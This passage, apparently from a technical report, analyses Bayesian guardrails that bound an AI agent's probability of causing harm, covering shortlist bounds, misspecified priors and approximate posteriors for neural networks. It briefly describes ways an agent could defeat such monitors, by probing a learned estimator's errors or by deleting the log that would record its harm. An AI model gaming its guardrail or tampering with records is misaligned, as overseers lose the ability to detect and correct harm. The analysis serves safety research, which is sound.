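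Applied to W, it gives Proposition 4.2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δP(i*), where P(i*) is its prior weight. For example, if the true theory has a prior weight of 10% and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior weight never falls below 0.5%.

This result can't be improved much, because a single unlucky observation can lower the true theory's weight by nearly as much as the result allows. Suppose the true theory starts with a weight of 10% and has only one rival. The true theory gives the first observation a probability of 5%, the rival gives it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. In the 5% of cases where that observation occurs, the true theory's weight drops to 0.55% and stays there.

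Two bounds on the probability of harm follow. The weaker one, Proposition 4.3, is the largest product of a theory's weight and the probability of harm under that theory, divided by δP(i*). In the three-theory example, the largest product is 10^-3, so with δ = 5% and P(i*) = 1% the bound is 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The stronger one uses the shortlist. Any theory with a weight of at least α is on it, because the combined weight in the rule never exceeds 1. So if

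α < δP(i*),

the true theory stays on the shortlist at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. This is Proposition 4.4. Proposition 4.5 adds that the highest harm probability on the shortlist is then at least q, since the true theory's own figure is among those compared.

The bound holds for every action at every moment simultaneously, which is an advantage over guarantees that assume exchangeable cases. If the true theory is on the shortlist, it is there for every version of a dangerous action, so an agent cannot defeat the bound by trying a thousand versions until one passes, as it could with a noisy estimate. This protection requires an exact calculation, because a learned approximation has errors that the agent can search for.

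### Pessimistic agents

The idea grew out of earlier work on pessimistic agents. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that keeps a posterior over theories of its environment. The agent selects theories from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across those theories is highest. It can also defer to a mentor, such as a human.

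Their main safety result is about events that have never happened before. For any such event E, within limits on how hard E is to compute, the chance that the agent is ever the one to cause it for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (k × P(i*)).

The constant k comes from the proof, which constructs a theory that copies the true one exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, both theories fit the data equally well, so the copy's weight stays a fixed fraction k of the true theory's. If β is high enough for the agent to include the copy, any plan that causes E is worth nothing in the worst case. The agent will then choose another plan or ask the mentor, even if it has never been told that E is bad or what E is.

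The required pessimism can be extreme. If k is 10^-6 and P(i*) is 1%, limiting the chance to 1% requires β = 1 − 10^-10. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with β = 99% could still outperform people, because people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real. That is plausible, but at β = 99% the formula gives an upper bound of a million on a probability, so the theorem guarantees nothing. People miss patterns that are 99.99999999% certain much less often, so the argument gives much less reason to expect an agent with the required β to outperform them.

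Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, introduced the shortlist with its cut-off α for an agent that imitates a human demonstrator. The agent takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted model of the demonstrator assigns to it. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability, which is larger when the models disagree more.

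In a toy test, the agent chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It considered about half a million possible models of the demonstrator, with α = 10^-14. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit. If all the models start with equal weights, this α keeps the chance of ever dropping the true model below about 5 in a billion. So a tiny α doesn't always prevent the agent from acting on its own. Here, every recommendation from the demonstrator was evidence about which model was right, and the wrong models soon dropped out.

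Theory does not explain why this example went so well. The general upper bound on how much the agent asks for help grows with 1/α³, and here it is about 10^50. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether a better proof could remove it.

### How small α has to be

A developer using the shortlist has to choose α below δP(i*), but doesn't know P(i*) because they don't know which theory is true. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true theory, but say they have no general advice on estimating that weight.

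A low threshold c guarantees a low total risk only if δ is also small. An action that passes the guardrail has a q of at most c if the bound holds, but q could have any value if the bound fails. The overall probability that an action passes and causes harm can therefore be as high as c + δ. With c = 10^-6 and the customary δ of 5%, the guarantee only limits this probability to about 5%, almost all of it from δ. This is a worst case, because losing the true theory from the shortlist does not necessarily lead to harm. Guaranteeing a total near 10^-6 requires a δ of about 10^-6 or less.

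In the three-theory example, suppose the theories started with equal prior weights. Then α = 0.05 supports no δ below 15%, and α = 0.005 supports none below 1.5%. The table shows what smaller values require:

| Prior weight of the true theory | δ | α must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 5% | 0.017 |
| 1/3 | 10^-6 | 3 × 10^-7 |
| 1% | 10^-6 | 10^-8 |
| 2^-30, for a theory 30 bits long | 10^-6 | 10^-15 |
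| 2^-1000, for a theory 1,000 bits long | 10^-6 | 10^-307 |

The last two rows use a prior that halves a theory's weight for every extra bit in its description. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of text, which is very short for a theory of how the world works.

With α = 10^-8, a theory with a weight of one in ten million can block an action on its own. If it gives the action a harm probability of 2 × 10^-6, it adds only 2 × 10^-13 to the posterior average but raises the bound above the threshold. If a fourth theory with that weight were added to A, B and C and predicted certain harm, the average would barely change, but the bound would rise from 0.1 to 1.

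The bound may not reduce the number of trials needed either. Suppose the true theory gives an action no chance of harm, and a rival theory with the same starting weight gives it a chance just above 10^-6. The rival stays on the shortlist until its weight falls below 10^-8, which takes about 18 million harm-free trials. A developer who only counted harm-free trials, without using any theories, would need about 14 million to show with the same confidence of 1 − 10^-6 that q is at most 10^-6. The Bayesian method has an advantage only if other evidence has already ruled out such rivals, as knowledge of a safety valve's design might do.

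If a rival predicts the data worse than the truth by one bit per observation, its posterior probability will fall below 10^-307 after about a thousand observations. The problematic rivals are those that have predicted all the data so far as well as the truth has.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit problem small enough to calculate every posterior exactly. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, like a gambler in front of several slot machines. This one has ten options, or arms. Each arm has ten features, each either zero or one, which the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines how much each feature is worth. The reward from an arm is the total value of its features plus random noise. There are 1,024 theories, one for each possible hidden list, all with equal prior weights.

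The bandit explodes and the episode ends if a single reward exceeds a threshold. The threshold is about the average reward of the best arm in a typical game, so pulling an arm whose average equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, which are also the most dangerous. This setup imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

Each episode lasted up to 25 steps. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared four guardrails, which block an arm if the following figure is above a threshold:

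| Guardrail | Figure it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | True harm probability | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Posterior average | Average over all theories | No explosions at low thresholds, many at higher ones; usually less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Largest product | Harm probability of the theory with the largest product | Very cautious |
| Shortlist | Highest harm probability on the shortlist | Depends heavily on α |

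Even perfect knowledge of the risks did not prevent explosions at a threshold of 0.1. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 93%.

When α was close to 0, the shortlist guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected very few actions, and the agent earned more reward, up to the point where it lost more from early explosions than it gained from the extra risk. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

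Those intermediate values of α are the least reassuring part of the results, because the guardrail was useful mostly at values where it had no guarantee. Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. At values low enough for a strong guarantee, the guardrail blocked nearly everything.

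A separate test measured how often the shortlist figure was at least as high as the true harm probability. For large α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees, but that was due to the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the figure was usually too low at these values of α.

The true theory was always among the 1,024, as both rules require. But the experiment did not meet the other conditions of the largest-product rule, because the agent's choices affected its data and different hidden lists could make identical predictions. Explosions were common, so the experiment provides no evidence about probabilities near 10^-6. It also had few theories, and every reward gave evidence about which one was true.

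### Overcaution

The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is how to avoid massively overestimating harm. They point out that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action. Cohen and Hutter's proof gives a way to construct such theories, which is to copy the true theory and add an exception, "until E happens, and then disaster". This works equally well when E is harmless, such as sending an email to a new customer.

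Suppose a theory's prior weight halves with every bit needed to write it down, and the true theory takes L bits, so its prior weight is 2^-L. A δ of 10^-6 is about 2^-20, so α has to be below 2^-(L+20). A copy of the true theory with a k-bit exception added has 2^-k times the true theory's weight until the exception is tested. Even when the true theory has nearly all the remaining weight, every copy with an untested exception shorter than about L + 20 bits stays on the shortlist. The guardrail therefore has to account for any untested exception up to the length of a complete description of the world. "This particular command, run today, causes a catastrophe" is much shorter than that, so with this prior, a guardrail that satisfies the theorem at δ = 10^-6 would block practically everything new.

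A developer can avoid this problem by considering only theories that leave no room for arbitrary exceptions. In the restaurant example, each model consisted of 12 numbers, and none could make an exception for one evening. But a narrower list of theories is more likely to leave out the true one, and then the theorem no longer applies.

### Asking a mentor

Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's work. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent asks the mentor for a decision when every plan looks worthless in the worst case, or when the mentor seems likely to earn clearly more. They prove that the probability of asking tends to zero over time, and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The agent can also do better. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between a large and a small reward, and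 the agent ends up choosing the large one more than half the time. But these results concern the very long run, and they include no figure for how long it takes.

For a guardrail, the mentor's demonstrations would help by reducing the weight of theories on which harm is more likely. In the three-theory example with α = 10^-8, if a mentor repeatedly performs the action without harm, C falls off the shortlist after about 130 demonstrations and the bound drops from 0.1 to 10^-4. The bound reaches 10^-6 only after B is removed too, which takes about 163,000 demonstrations. So a mentor can quickly remove a theory on which harm is likely, but needs far more demonstrations than most people could provide to remove one on which it is rare. And if C is right, a mentor who performs the action 130 times is almost certain to cause harm.

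A mentor could also loosen the condition on α. If the mentor makes all the decisions during an initial period, the posterior at the end can serve as the new prior, and Cohen and Hutter expect the true theory's weight to be quite large by then. At a weight of one half, α would only need to be below 5 × 10^-7 for δ = 10^-6. This works best when the wrong theories make incorrect predictions early. Cohen and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which many theories are each wrong at only one moment, and that moment is different for each theory. The data then eliminate them one at a time, and the true theory gains weight very slowly. Wrong theories about severe harms are probably closer to this second case, since a careful mentor avoids the situations in which their predictions would be wrong.

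### The other open problems

The remaining problems concern whether anyone can calculate the bound. Bengio and colleagues ask how to estimate the posterior efficiently, and suggest training neural networks to do it. They consider the shortlist much harder to approximate than the posterior. With α = 10^-8, a theory can be on the shortlist even if random draws from the posterior would find it only about once in a hundred million attempts. If the leading theory has a weight of 0.9, the shortlist can contain up to about ten million theories. Before each action, the guardrail would have to find the one that gives the highest probability of harm.

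A full theory of the world may also be too large to handle. The authors hope for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong before they take a risk. They also want the system to interpret a description of harm in ordinary language and consider several readings where the wording is ambiguous. The learned estimates will contain errors, and the agent may discover actions that exploit them. The propositions do not account for these errors, so even a correct choice of α would not protect against them.

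### From the bound back to the average

LawZero's newer design does not use the shortlist. Its log-odds rule relies on the predictor's estimates of the posterior average, and in their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also measure safety against that average rather than the true probabilities. If C were the true theory in the example above, the real risk would be 0.1, but a predictor that exactly matched the posterior average of about 10^-3 would still count as accurate. The design avoids having to choose α, and a single far-fetched theory can no longer lead it to block everything, but it is no longer meant to bound the risk in the actual world.

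The newer paper also considers how small risks add up, which matters for either approach. A guardrail that approves each answer separately may approve many that are dangerous together. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of the same harm by 0.01 and the effects accumulate, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the whole sequence as a separate assumption that developers must check. They suggest dividing the total allowed risk among the answers. If a million answers could raise the log-odds by no more than 0.1 in total, each could raise them by only 10^-7, so the predictor would have to distinguish harm probabilities that differ by one part in ten million.

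## When the prior or every theory is wrong

The Bayesian bounds require realizability, which means that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior weight above zero. This is hard to satisfy because a complete theory of an agent's surroundings would have to cover the people who read its emails and the other programs on its network. A list of all possible computer programs might contain such a theory, but nobody can calculate with that list. Any list short enough to use almost certainly leaves out the true theory, which statisticians call misspecification.

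### Where the weight goes

The posterior weights always add up to 1, so some theories will have high weights even if all of them are false. When observations are independent, these are usually the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P*(z) is the true probability of an observation z and P_τ(z) is its probability under theory τ, the relative entropy is

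D = Σ P*(z) ln(P*(z) / P_τ(z)).

D is how much worse a theory's log score is than the truth's, on average, per observation. If one theory's D is smaller than another's by 0.01, each observation raises its log-odds relative to the other by 0.01 on average. Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence result for independent data can be adapted to misspecification by replacing the true theory with the closest ones.

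They also give an example in which the posterior never settles. A coin is fair, but the prior gives equal weight to two theories, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it does so 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Getting 100 more heads than tails is ordinary in 10,000 tosses, and it produces odds of 4 × 10^17 to 1. Later, tails will lead by as much, and the posterior will become just as certain of the 40% theory. These reversals continue forever. If only one of the theories predicted that an action was harmful, a guardrail would block the action for long periods and allow it for others, purely by chance.

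### Close to the truth but wrong about harm

A theory can be the closest one on the list and still be badly wrong about harm. Suppose each action has a routine outcome, such as whether a web page has changed since the last visit, and may independently cause harm. Two theories are available, and both are false:

| | Routine outcome | Harm | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 52.2% | 10^-4 | 0 |
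| Theory A | 50% | 10^-4 | 9.7 × 10^-4 |
| Theory B | 52.2% | 10^-6 | 3.6 × 10^-4 |

Theory A is exactly right about harm but slightly wrong about web pages, while theory B is right about web pages but underestimates harm a hundredfold. B is closer to the truth in relative entropy, because harm is so rare that underestimating it adds little. After 100,000 actions, the log-odds favour B by about 61 on average, or roughly 10^26 to 1, even though about ten of those actions have caused harm. The posterior average probability of harm is then 10^-6, so the guardrail with c = 10^-6 allows every action, and a million actions a day cause 100 harms.

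A developer could fix this example by adding a third theory that combines B's routine predictions with A's harm probability. That works because the two events are separate here. In a realistic theory, the same assumptions about people and software produce both kinds of prediction, so a developer can't simply take one kind from A and the other from B.

### When more data make things worse

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that when every theory on the list is wrong, the posterior can move away from the best one as data arrive.

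In their simplest example, a fair coin decides how each data point is made. After heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is zero plus some noise. After tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The theories are polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, and each assumes the same amount of noise at every x. The correct curve, the flat line y = 0, belongs to the simplest class, which has substantial prior weight. The theories are wrong only about the noise, which is absent from half of the points. After 100 points, the Bayesian average was a wavy curve that predicted new data badly, even though the noiseless points lie exactly on the correct line. When the researchers used only the noisy points, for which the assumption about noise was correct, the same method worked very well.

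This happens because an average of theories can behave unlike any of them. Many wavy curves pass close to zero at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so averaging them gives forecasts that are confident at x = 0 and vaguer elsewhere. This resembles the real pattern of noise better than any single theory on the list does, so the average gets an excellent log score even though most of its weight is on bad curves.

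The main experiment used up to 50 possible inputs, of which only four mattered. After about 90 data points, the average had beaten the best single theory by a margin that would have had a probability below e^-30, about 10^-13, if the model and prior had been right. The posterior's error estimates were also too low. The posterior eventually recovered, but it needed much more data with 100 possible inputs than with 50. The extra inputs did no damage when the assumption about noise was correct.

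Grünwald and van Ommen describe their example as "evilly chosen". Their results suggest that the posterior would never recover if the number of inputs were unlimited, but they did not prove this. The problem isn't unique to Bayesian methods. In their longer 2014 report, cross-validation, which chooses between models by testing them on held-out data, also had serious trouble with this kind of data.

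A guardrail that uses the posterior average has some protection even if every theory is wrong. For every theory τ on the list, the average gives the data a probability of at least P(τ) × P(D | τ), so its total log penalty can exceed τ's by at most ln(1/P(τ)). But the total covers every prediction the system makes, and as theory B above shows, good routine predictions can easily offset bad ones about harm. The shortlist rule has less protection because it takes its bound from individual theories, and the failures in the experiment came from individual theories.

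### Priors that mislead

If there are uncountably many theories, the prior can cause trouble even when one of them is true. A smooth prior over a coin's chance of heads gives zero weight to every exact value between 0 and 1. That alone does no harm, because the posterior still converges to the true value if every interval around it has some weight.

Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that when an observation can take infinitely many values, a prior that gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the true distribution may still fail to converge on it. In 1963 Freedman constructed such a prior over the distributions on the positive integers, and its posterior becomes certain of a different distribution from the true one. Doob's theorem allows this because it guarantees convergence except for a set of truths to which the prior gives a total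 probability of zero, and the actual truth may be in that set. Someone with this prior would be sure in advance of finding the right answer, yet would grow more and more convinced of a wrong one.

Some statisticians objected that Freedman had to know the true distribution to build the prior, as *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) recounts. Freedman produced further examples in 1965. Diaconis and Freedman then turned to priors that practising Bayesians had proposed. One was for estimating a quantity from measurements whose errors have an unknown symmetric distribution. When the true value is zero and the errors follow certain distributions with three peaks, the estimate ends up near a wrong value γ about half the time and near −γ the other half. The mean or median of the measurements would have given zero. In a comment published with Diaconis and Freedman's paper, Andrew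 Barron replied that this type of prior, the Dirichlet, was a poor choice.

People still make such choices. Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, describes a mistake he came across as a reviewer. An analyst has a guess about the distribution of some data but isn't sure how much to trust it, so the model includes a parameter α, which sets how many observations the guess counts as. (This α is unrelated to the shortlist's cut-off.) The analyst puts a prior on α and estimates it from the data. But under the model, repeated values are likely unless α is large, and continuous measurements never repeat exactly. Each new measurement that differs from all the earlier ones is therefore evidence for a larger α, even if the guess is terrible.

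Three priors on α that all look like reasonable ways to express ignorance give different results, depending on how quickly they fall off at large values. With a bell-shaped prior, the posterior converges to the truth. With an exponential prior whose mean is 1, it converges to a mixture of about 68% truth and 32% guess. With a heavy-tailed Cauchy prior, it converges to the guess, so if the guess gave some large loss a probability of 10^-8 and the true figure was 10^-4, the analyst would still believe 10^-8 after a billion observations.

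Linero also cites a theorem by Lorraine Schwartz, which shows that a prior avoids such failures if it gives positive total weight to the theories within any given relative entropy of the truth, however small. Bengio and colleagues avoid the issue by considering only countable lists of theories, in which the truth can have a weight of its own, though for a realistic theory that weight can be extremely small.

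### A truth that takes 1,000 bits

A simplicity prior gives a theory of K bits a weight of about 2^-K, or 10^-301 for K = 1,000. With δ = 10^-6, the weaker of the two bounds for dependent data multiplies the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability by about 10^307. For the bound to fall to 10^-6, every theory that predicts certain harm must have a posterior weight below 10^-313.

The shortlist avoids this multiplication, but its cut-off must be below 10^-307. With a cut-off of 10^-8, it took about 18 million harm-free trials to remove a rival theory that gave a harmless action a harm probability just above 10^-6. With a cut-off of 10^-307, it takes about 707 million trials, or nearly two years at a million trials a day. Each extra bit in the true theory adds 693,000 trials. If the true theory took a million bits, about as much data as a small photograph, removing the rival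 would take 1,900 years at that rate.

The posterior average handles a small prior weight better. If the true theory is on the list and the system observes every harm, the total log penalty for errors is expected to be at most K ln 2, or 693 for K = 1,000. Underestimating a harm probability of 10^-4 by a factor of 100 adds an expected 3.6 × 10^-4 to this penalty per action. The bound therefore allows this error on up to about 1.9 million actions, which would cause about 190 harms. A company could probably tolerate that many misdirected emails while its guardrail learned, but that many regional power cuts would be unacceptable.

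### Harm and recorded harm

These calculations assume that the data show correctly whether harm occurred. In practice, a predictor learns from a record, such as a log file, a sensor reading or a human report. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that make the same predictions about everything except harm. In one, the harm variable is 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other, it is 1 when the record shows harm. As long as the record is accurate, both theories give the data the same probability, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value.

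The theories make different predictions about an action that damages the record. Suppose an agent could delete a hospital's files and the log that would have recorded the deletion. The real-harm theory predicts harm, and the recorded-harm theory predicts none. If the agent goes ahead, the log shows nothing. If the real-harm theory had given a 99.9% probability to a log entry showing harm, its weight relative to the recorded-harm theory then falls by a factor of 1,000, although it was right about what happened. From then on, the data come from the recorded-harm theory, so the guarantees apply to that theory instead of the real-harm theory.

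Bengio and colleagues partly address this by counting tampering with the record as a harm in itself. If α is small enough, both theories are very likely to stay on the shortlist until the record first fails. The real-harm theory then gives a high harm probability to any action that would tamper with the record, and the guardrail blocks it. This can work without any past example of tampering, which matters because the system has to prevent the first one.

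How small α has to be depends on the prior. Describing a log entry may take fewer bits than describing harm to people. If the difference is 50 bits, a simplicity prior gives the real-harm theory about 10^-15 of its rival's weight. A posterior average would then give the deletion a harm probability of about 10^-15 and allow it. The shortlist would block the deletion only if α were below about 10^-15, and an α that small would also admit many far-fetched theories that predict harm from ordinary actions.

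The answer also doesn't cover records that fail without tampering. A sensor can break, a victim may never complain, and some injuries take years to appear. If the record was incomplete from the start, the real-harm theory has been losing weight all along. Developers can reduce this problem by auditing a sample of cases another way, such as by interviewing patients instead of reading the log, but this helps only with harms that the audit can detect.

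### Giving the data less influence

One repair for misspecification is to make the posterior react more slowly. A tempered posterior gives each theory a weight proportional to

P(τ) × P(D | τ)^η,

where η is between 0 and 1. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. Grünwald and van Ommen found that a value of about 0.4 restored good predictions in the example with the wavy curves. At that value, 100 observations count as 40, so learning takes about 2.5 times as long. The 46,500 harm-free trials that separated 10^-6 from 10^-4 in the earlier example would become about 116,000.

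The right η depends on the unknown truth. Choosing it by Bayesian methods failed in their experiments, because those methods favor values of η with the same deceptively good log score that caused the problem. Their alternative, SafeBayes, scores each η by how well individual theories drawn from its posterior predict the next observation, rather than by how well the average of those theories predicts it. They tried 25 values of η and had to update the posterior for each one after every data point. This takes little compute for polynomials but would take a great deal for a large model. The chosen η can also depend on the order of the data.

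Tempering doesn't help when the closest theory on the list is wrong about harm. In the web page example, η = 0.4 reduces the odds in favour of theory B from 10^26 to about 3 × 10^10, which makes no practical difference to the guardrail. In their supplementary material, Grünwald and van Ommen discuss a more radical change, which is to weigh theories by their performance on the task instead of by the probability they give to all the data. A guardrail could weigh theories only by how well they predict harm. That would favour theory A, but it would discard the evidence from routine events, which is most of the evidence available about harms that have never happened.

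Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification*, limit the influence of the prior instead. Bayes' rule is equivalent to finding the weights that best balance fit to the data against a penalty for moving away from the prior. Usually this penalty can be infinite, so a theory with a prior weight of zero stays at zero whatever the data. Mildner and colleagues put an upper limit on the penalty and prove that, under certain conditions, the weights then concentrate on the best-fitting theories whatever the prior was. This method requires solving an optimisation problem instead of applying Bayes' rule, and it still requires data that identify which theory fits best.

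### Admitting more uncertainty

A developer who doesn't trust any single prior can use a set of them and report the range of answers, an approach known as imprecise probability. In the previous section's example with three theories, theory C had a posterior weight of 1% and a harm probability of 0.1. If the developer allows C's prior odds to be up to ten times higher or lower, the posterior average ranges from about 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3. A cautious guardrail would compare the top of the range with c.

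The set of priors has to be narrow to be useful. Mildner and colleagues mention a classical form in which the prior is (1 − ε) times a reference prior plus ε times some other prior. If the other prior can be anything, it can put all its weight on a theory that copies the reference prior's past predictions and adds that the next action will be a disaster. The top of the range of harm probabilities is then at least ε for every action, so an ε of even 0.001% makes the guardrail with c = 10^-6 block everything. To exclude such theories, the developer has to judge which ones are reasonable, which they hoped to avoid. The guardrail also has to search the whole set for the worst case before each action.

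Another option is to reserve some weight r for "none of these theories", which raises the estimate in the same way as the earlier correction for flawed calculations. But r is hard to update, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each option, and "none of these" makes no specific predictions. A developer could assign 50% to each answer to every yes-or-no question under "none of these". A theory that correctly assigns 52.2% to routine events would then outweigh "none of these" by a million to one after about 14,000 observations, even if that theory was badly wrong about harm.

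Keeping r fixed avoids this, but makes the caution about unfamiliar actions permanent. The developer could also raise r when the listed theories fail a test. The e^-30 event in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment clearly showed that something was wrong with the model, and a program could check for such events automatically, but it would detect only failures that affect ordinary data.

Partial theories would address the cause of the problem, because a theory of how one backup system works is much shorter than a theory of the world, and the right one is more likely to be on the list. If the relevant theory took 100 bits instead of 1,000, the 707 million trials above would fall to about 83 million. But Bengio and colleagues have no bound for partial theories yet, and someone would have to show that the parts left out don't matter. For example, a theory of the backup system may fit years of data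 and still fail when another program starts writing to the same disk.

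## Posteriors over the weights of large networks

A Bayesian predictor needs a list of theories, and a neural network comes with one. Each setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, makes its own predictions and so counts as a theory. Ordinary training picks a single setting that fits the data well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all the settings and averages their predictions. If w stands for the weights,

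P(harm | a, D) = ∫ P(harm | a, w) × P(w | D) dw.

This is the posterior predictive probability again, with an integral in place of the sum.

### Why nobody can compute the posterior exactly

Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

P(w | D) = P(D | w) × P(w) / P(D).

For any one setting w, the numerator is easy to compute by running the network on the data. The denominator is an integral over every possible setting. If a developer approximated it by trying every combination of ten values per weight, a network with ten weights would need 10^10 runs through the data, and one with 70 billion weights would need 10^70,000,000,000.

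Sampling algorithms can avoid computing P(D). *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that they need only a function proportional to the posterior, because P(D) cancels when they compare two settings of the weights. But the posterior also has a very complicated shape. Reordering the 100 units in a hidden layer leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so every good setting has about 10^158 equivalents elsewhere in weight space.

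A natural shortcut is to replace the posterior with a Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve. It has a mean for each weight and a table of covariances, which describe how each pair of weights varies together. For 70 billion weights, the table has about 5 × 10^21 entries. Half are duplicates, but storing the rest at two bytes each would still fill about five billion one-terabyte drives, compared with 140 gigabytes for the network itself.

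### What the approximations discard

A simple example of what can go wrong is a network with two weights, which multiplies its input by u and the result by v. If the data show that the output equals the input to within about 1%, uv must be close to 1, but the weights (u, v) could be (1, 1), (2, 0.5) or (−1, −1), which all fit equally well. With a standard Gaussian prior on both weights, the posterior forms two curved ridges, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Along a ridge, each weight typically varies by about 0.5 while the other changes to keep uv close to 1.

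**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** (HMC) treats the current setting as a particle sliding over a landscape in which probable settings lie low. It gives the particle a random push, follows it for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects its final position. With unlimited time, the accepted settings are samples from the exact posterior. In the example, HMC would follow the bend of one ridge but practically never cross to the other. This doesn't affect its predictions here because both ridges make the same ones. HMC needs a lot of computation because every small step uses all the training data. Faster versions use a small batch of data per step and usually skip the accept-or-reject check, which introduces some bias.

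**The Laplace approximation** starts from a trained network and fits a Gaussian to the curvature around it. This captures the local trade-offs between weights but misses the other ridge and the bend. From u = v = 1, it varies the weights along the straight line u = 1 + a, v = 1 − a, so their product is 1 − a². With a typically around 0.5, the sampled networks multiply their input by 0.75 on average, which the data clearly rule out. *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024) mentions that sampling from a Laplace approximation can make a network underconfident for this kind of reason. Replacing the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights reduces the problem. Large networks need further shortcuts, because the full curvature table is as big as the covariance table.

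**Variational inference** chooses a simple family of distributions and trains to find the member closest to the posterior. The usual family is Gaussians with a separate variance for each weight and no covariances, so 70 billion weights need only 70 billion variances. Without covariances, the approximation can't represent one weight changing while another compensates, so in the example it gives each weight an uncertainty of about 0.01 instead of 0.5. The predictions are still good in the example, but in a large network the combinations of weights it leaves out may include some that predict differently.

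**Monte Carlo dropout** switches off a random share of the network's connections, such as 10%, on each run and averages several runs. As an approximate posterior, it gives each weight either its trained value or zero. It's easy to do, but the spread depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the developer usually picks in advance. Switching off either weight in the example gives an output of zero, which no plausible setting of the weights would produce.

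**Deep ensembles** consist of several networks trained from different random starting points. They can find separate peaks of the posterior, including both ridges in the example, but they don't capture the width of each peak. The members are also weighted equally, regardless of how much of the posterior lies around each one.

A developer can also apply one of these methods to **a small part of the network**, such as the last layer. If that layer has 10,000 weights, its full covariance matrix has 10^8 entries, which fits in an ordinary computer's memory. However, all the sampled networks have the same earlier layers. If those layers represent a dangerous command and a safe one in the same way, every sampled network will give both commands the same estimated probability of harm.

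### The cold posterior effect

These methods all assume that the exact posterior would be worth having. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, cast doubt on that. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. At T = 0.1 it is the posterior that would result from counting every data point ten times and sharpening the prior to match. (Temperature scaling is a different technique.)

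For a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the ordinary posterior (T = 1) predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network. Temperatures below 0.1 gave much better results, and even T = 0.0001 beat both the ordinary posterior and the single network. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect.

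Setting T below 1 is the reverse of the tempering that Grünwald and van Ommen recommended, which makes the posterior react more slowly to data. It would also be dangerous in a guardrail. If two theories have posterior weights of 0.999 and 0.001, setting T = 0.1 raises the odds between them to the tenth power, from about a thousand to one to about 10^30 to one. The minority theory would then have almost no effect on the average, although the reason for averaging was to include such theories.

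Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether their sampler caused the effect. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior, it agreed closely with HMC, and T = 1 was best, as theory predicts. They then examined the prior, a standard Gaussian on every weight. A typical network drawn from it put nearly all the photographs into the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption about photographs. But changing the Gaussian's width did not remove the effect.

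Later work found other causes. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reran the earlier code without data augmentation (adding flipped and cropped copies of each image), and the effect disappeared. The copies carry some extra information that the formula for the posterior doesn't count, so a lower temperature may partly correct for them. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with augmentation alone, the prior alone, or curation alone, where curation means that people selected the examples in the dataset. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), the effect occurs only when the posterior underfits.

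In most of these explanations, the model was misspecified because the prior or the likelihood didn't describe how the data came about. Such failures don't count against Bayes' rule itself, but they make it harder to use in practice. A guardrail would learn from logs and web pages full of selected and repeated material, and nobody knows how many independent observations a million such pages amount to.

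### Near-exact sampling on a small network

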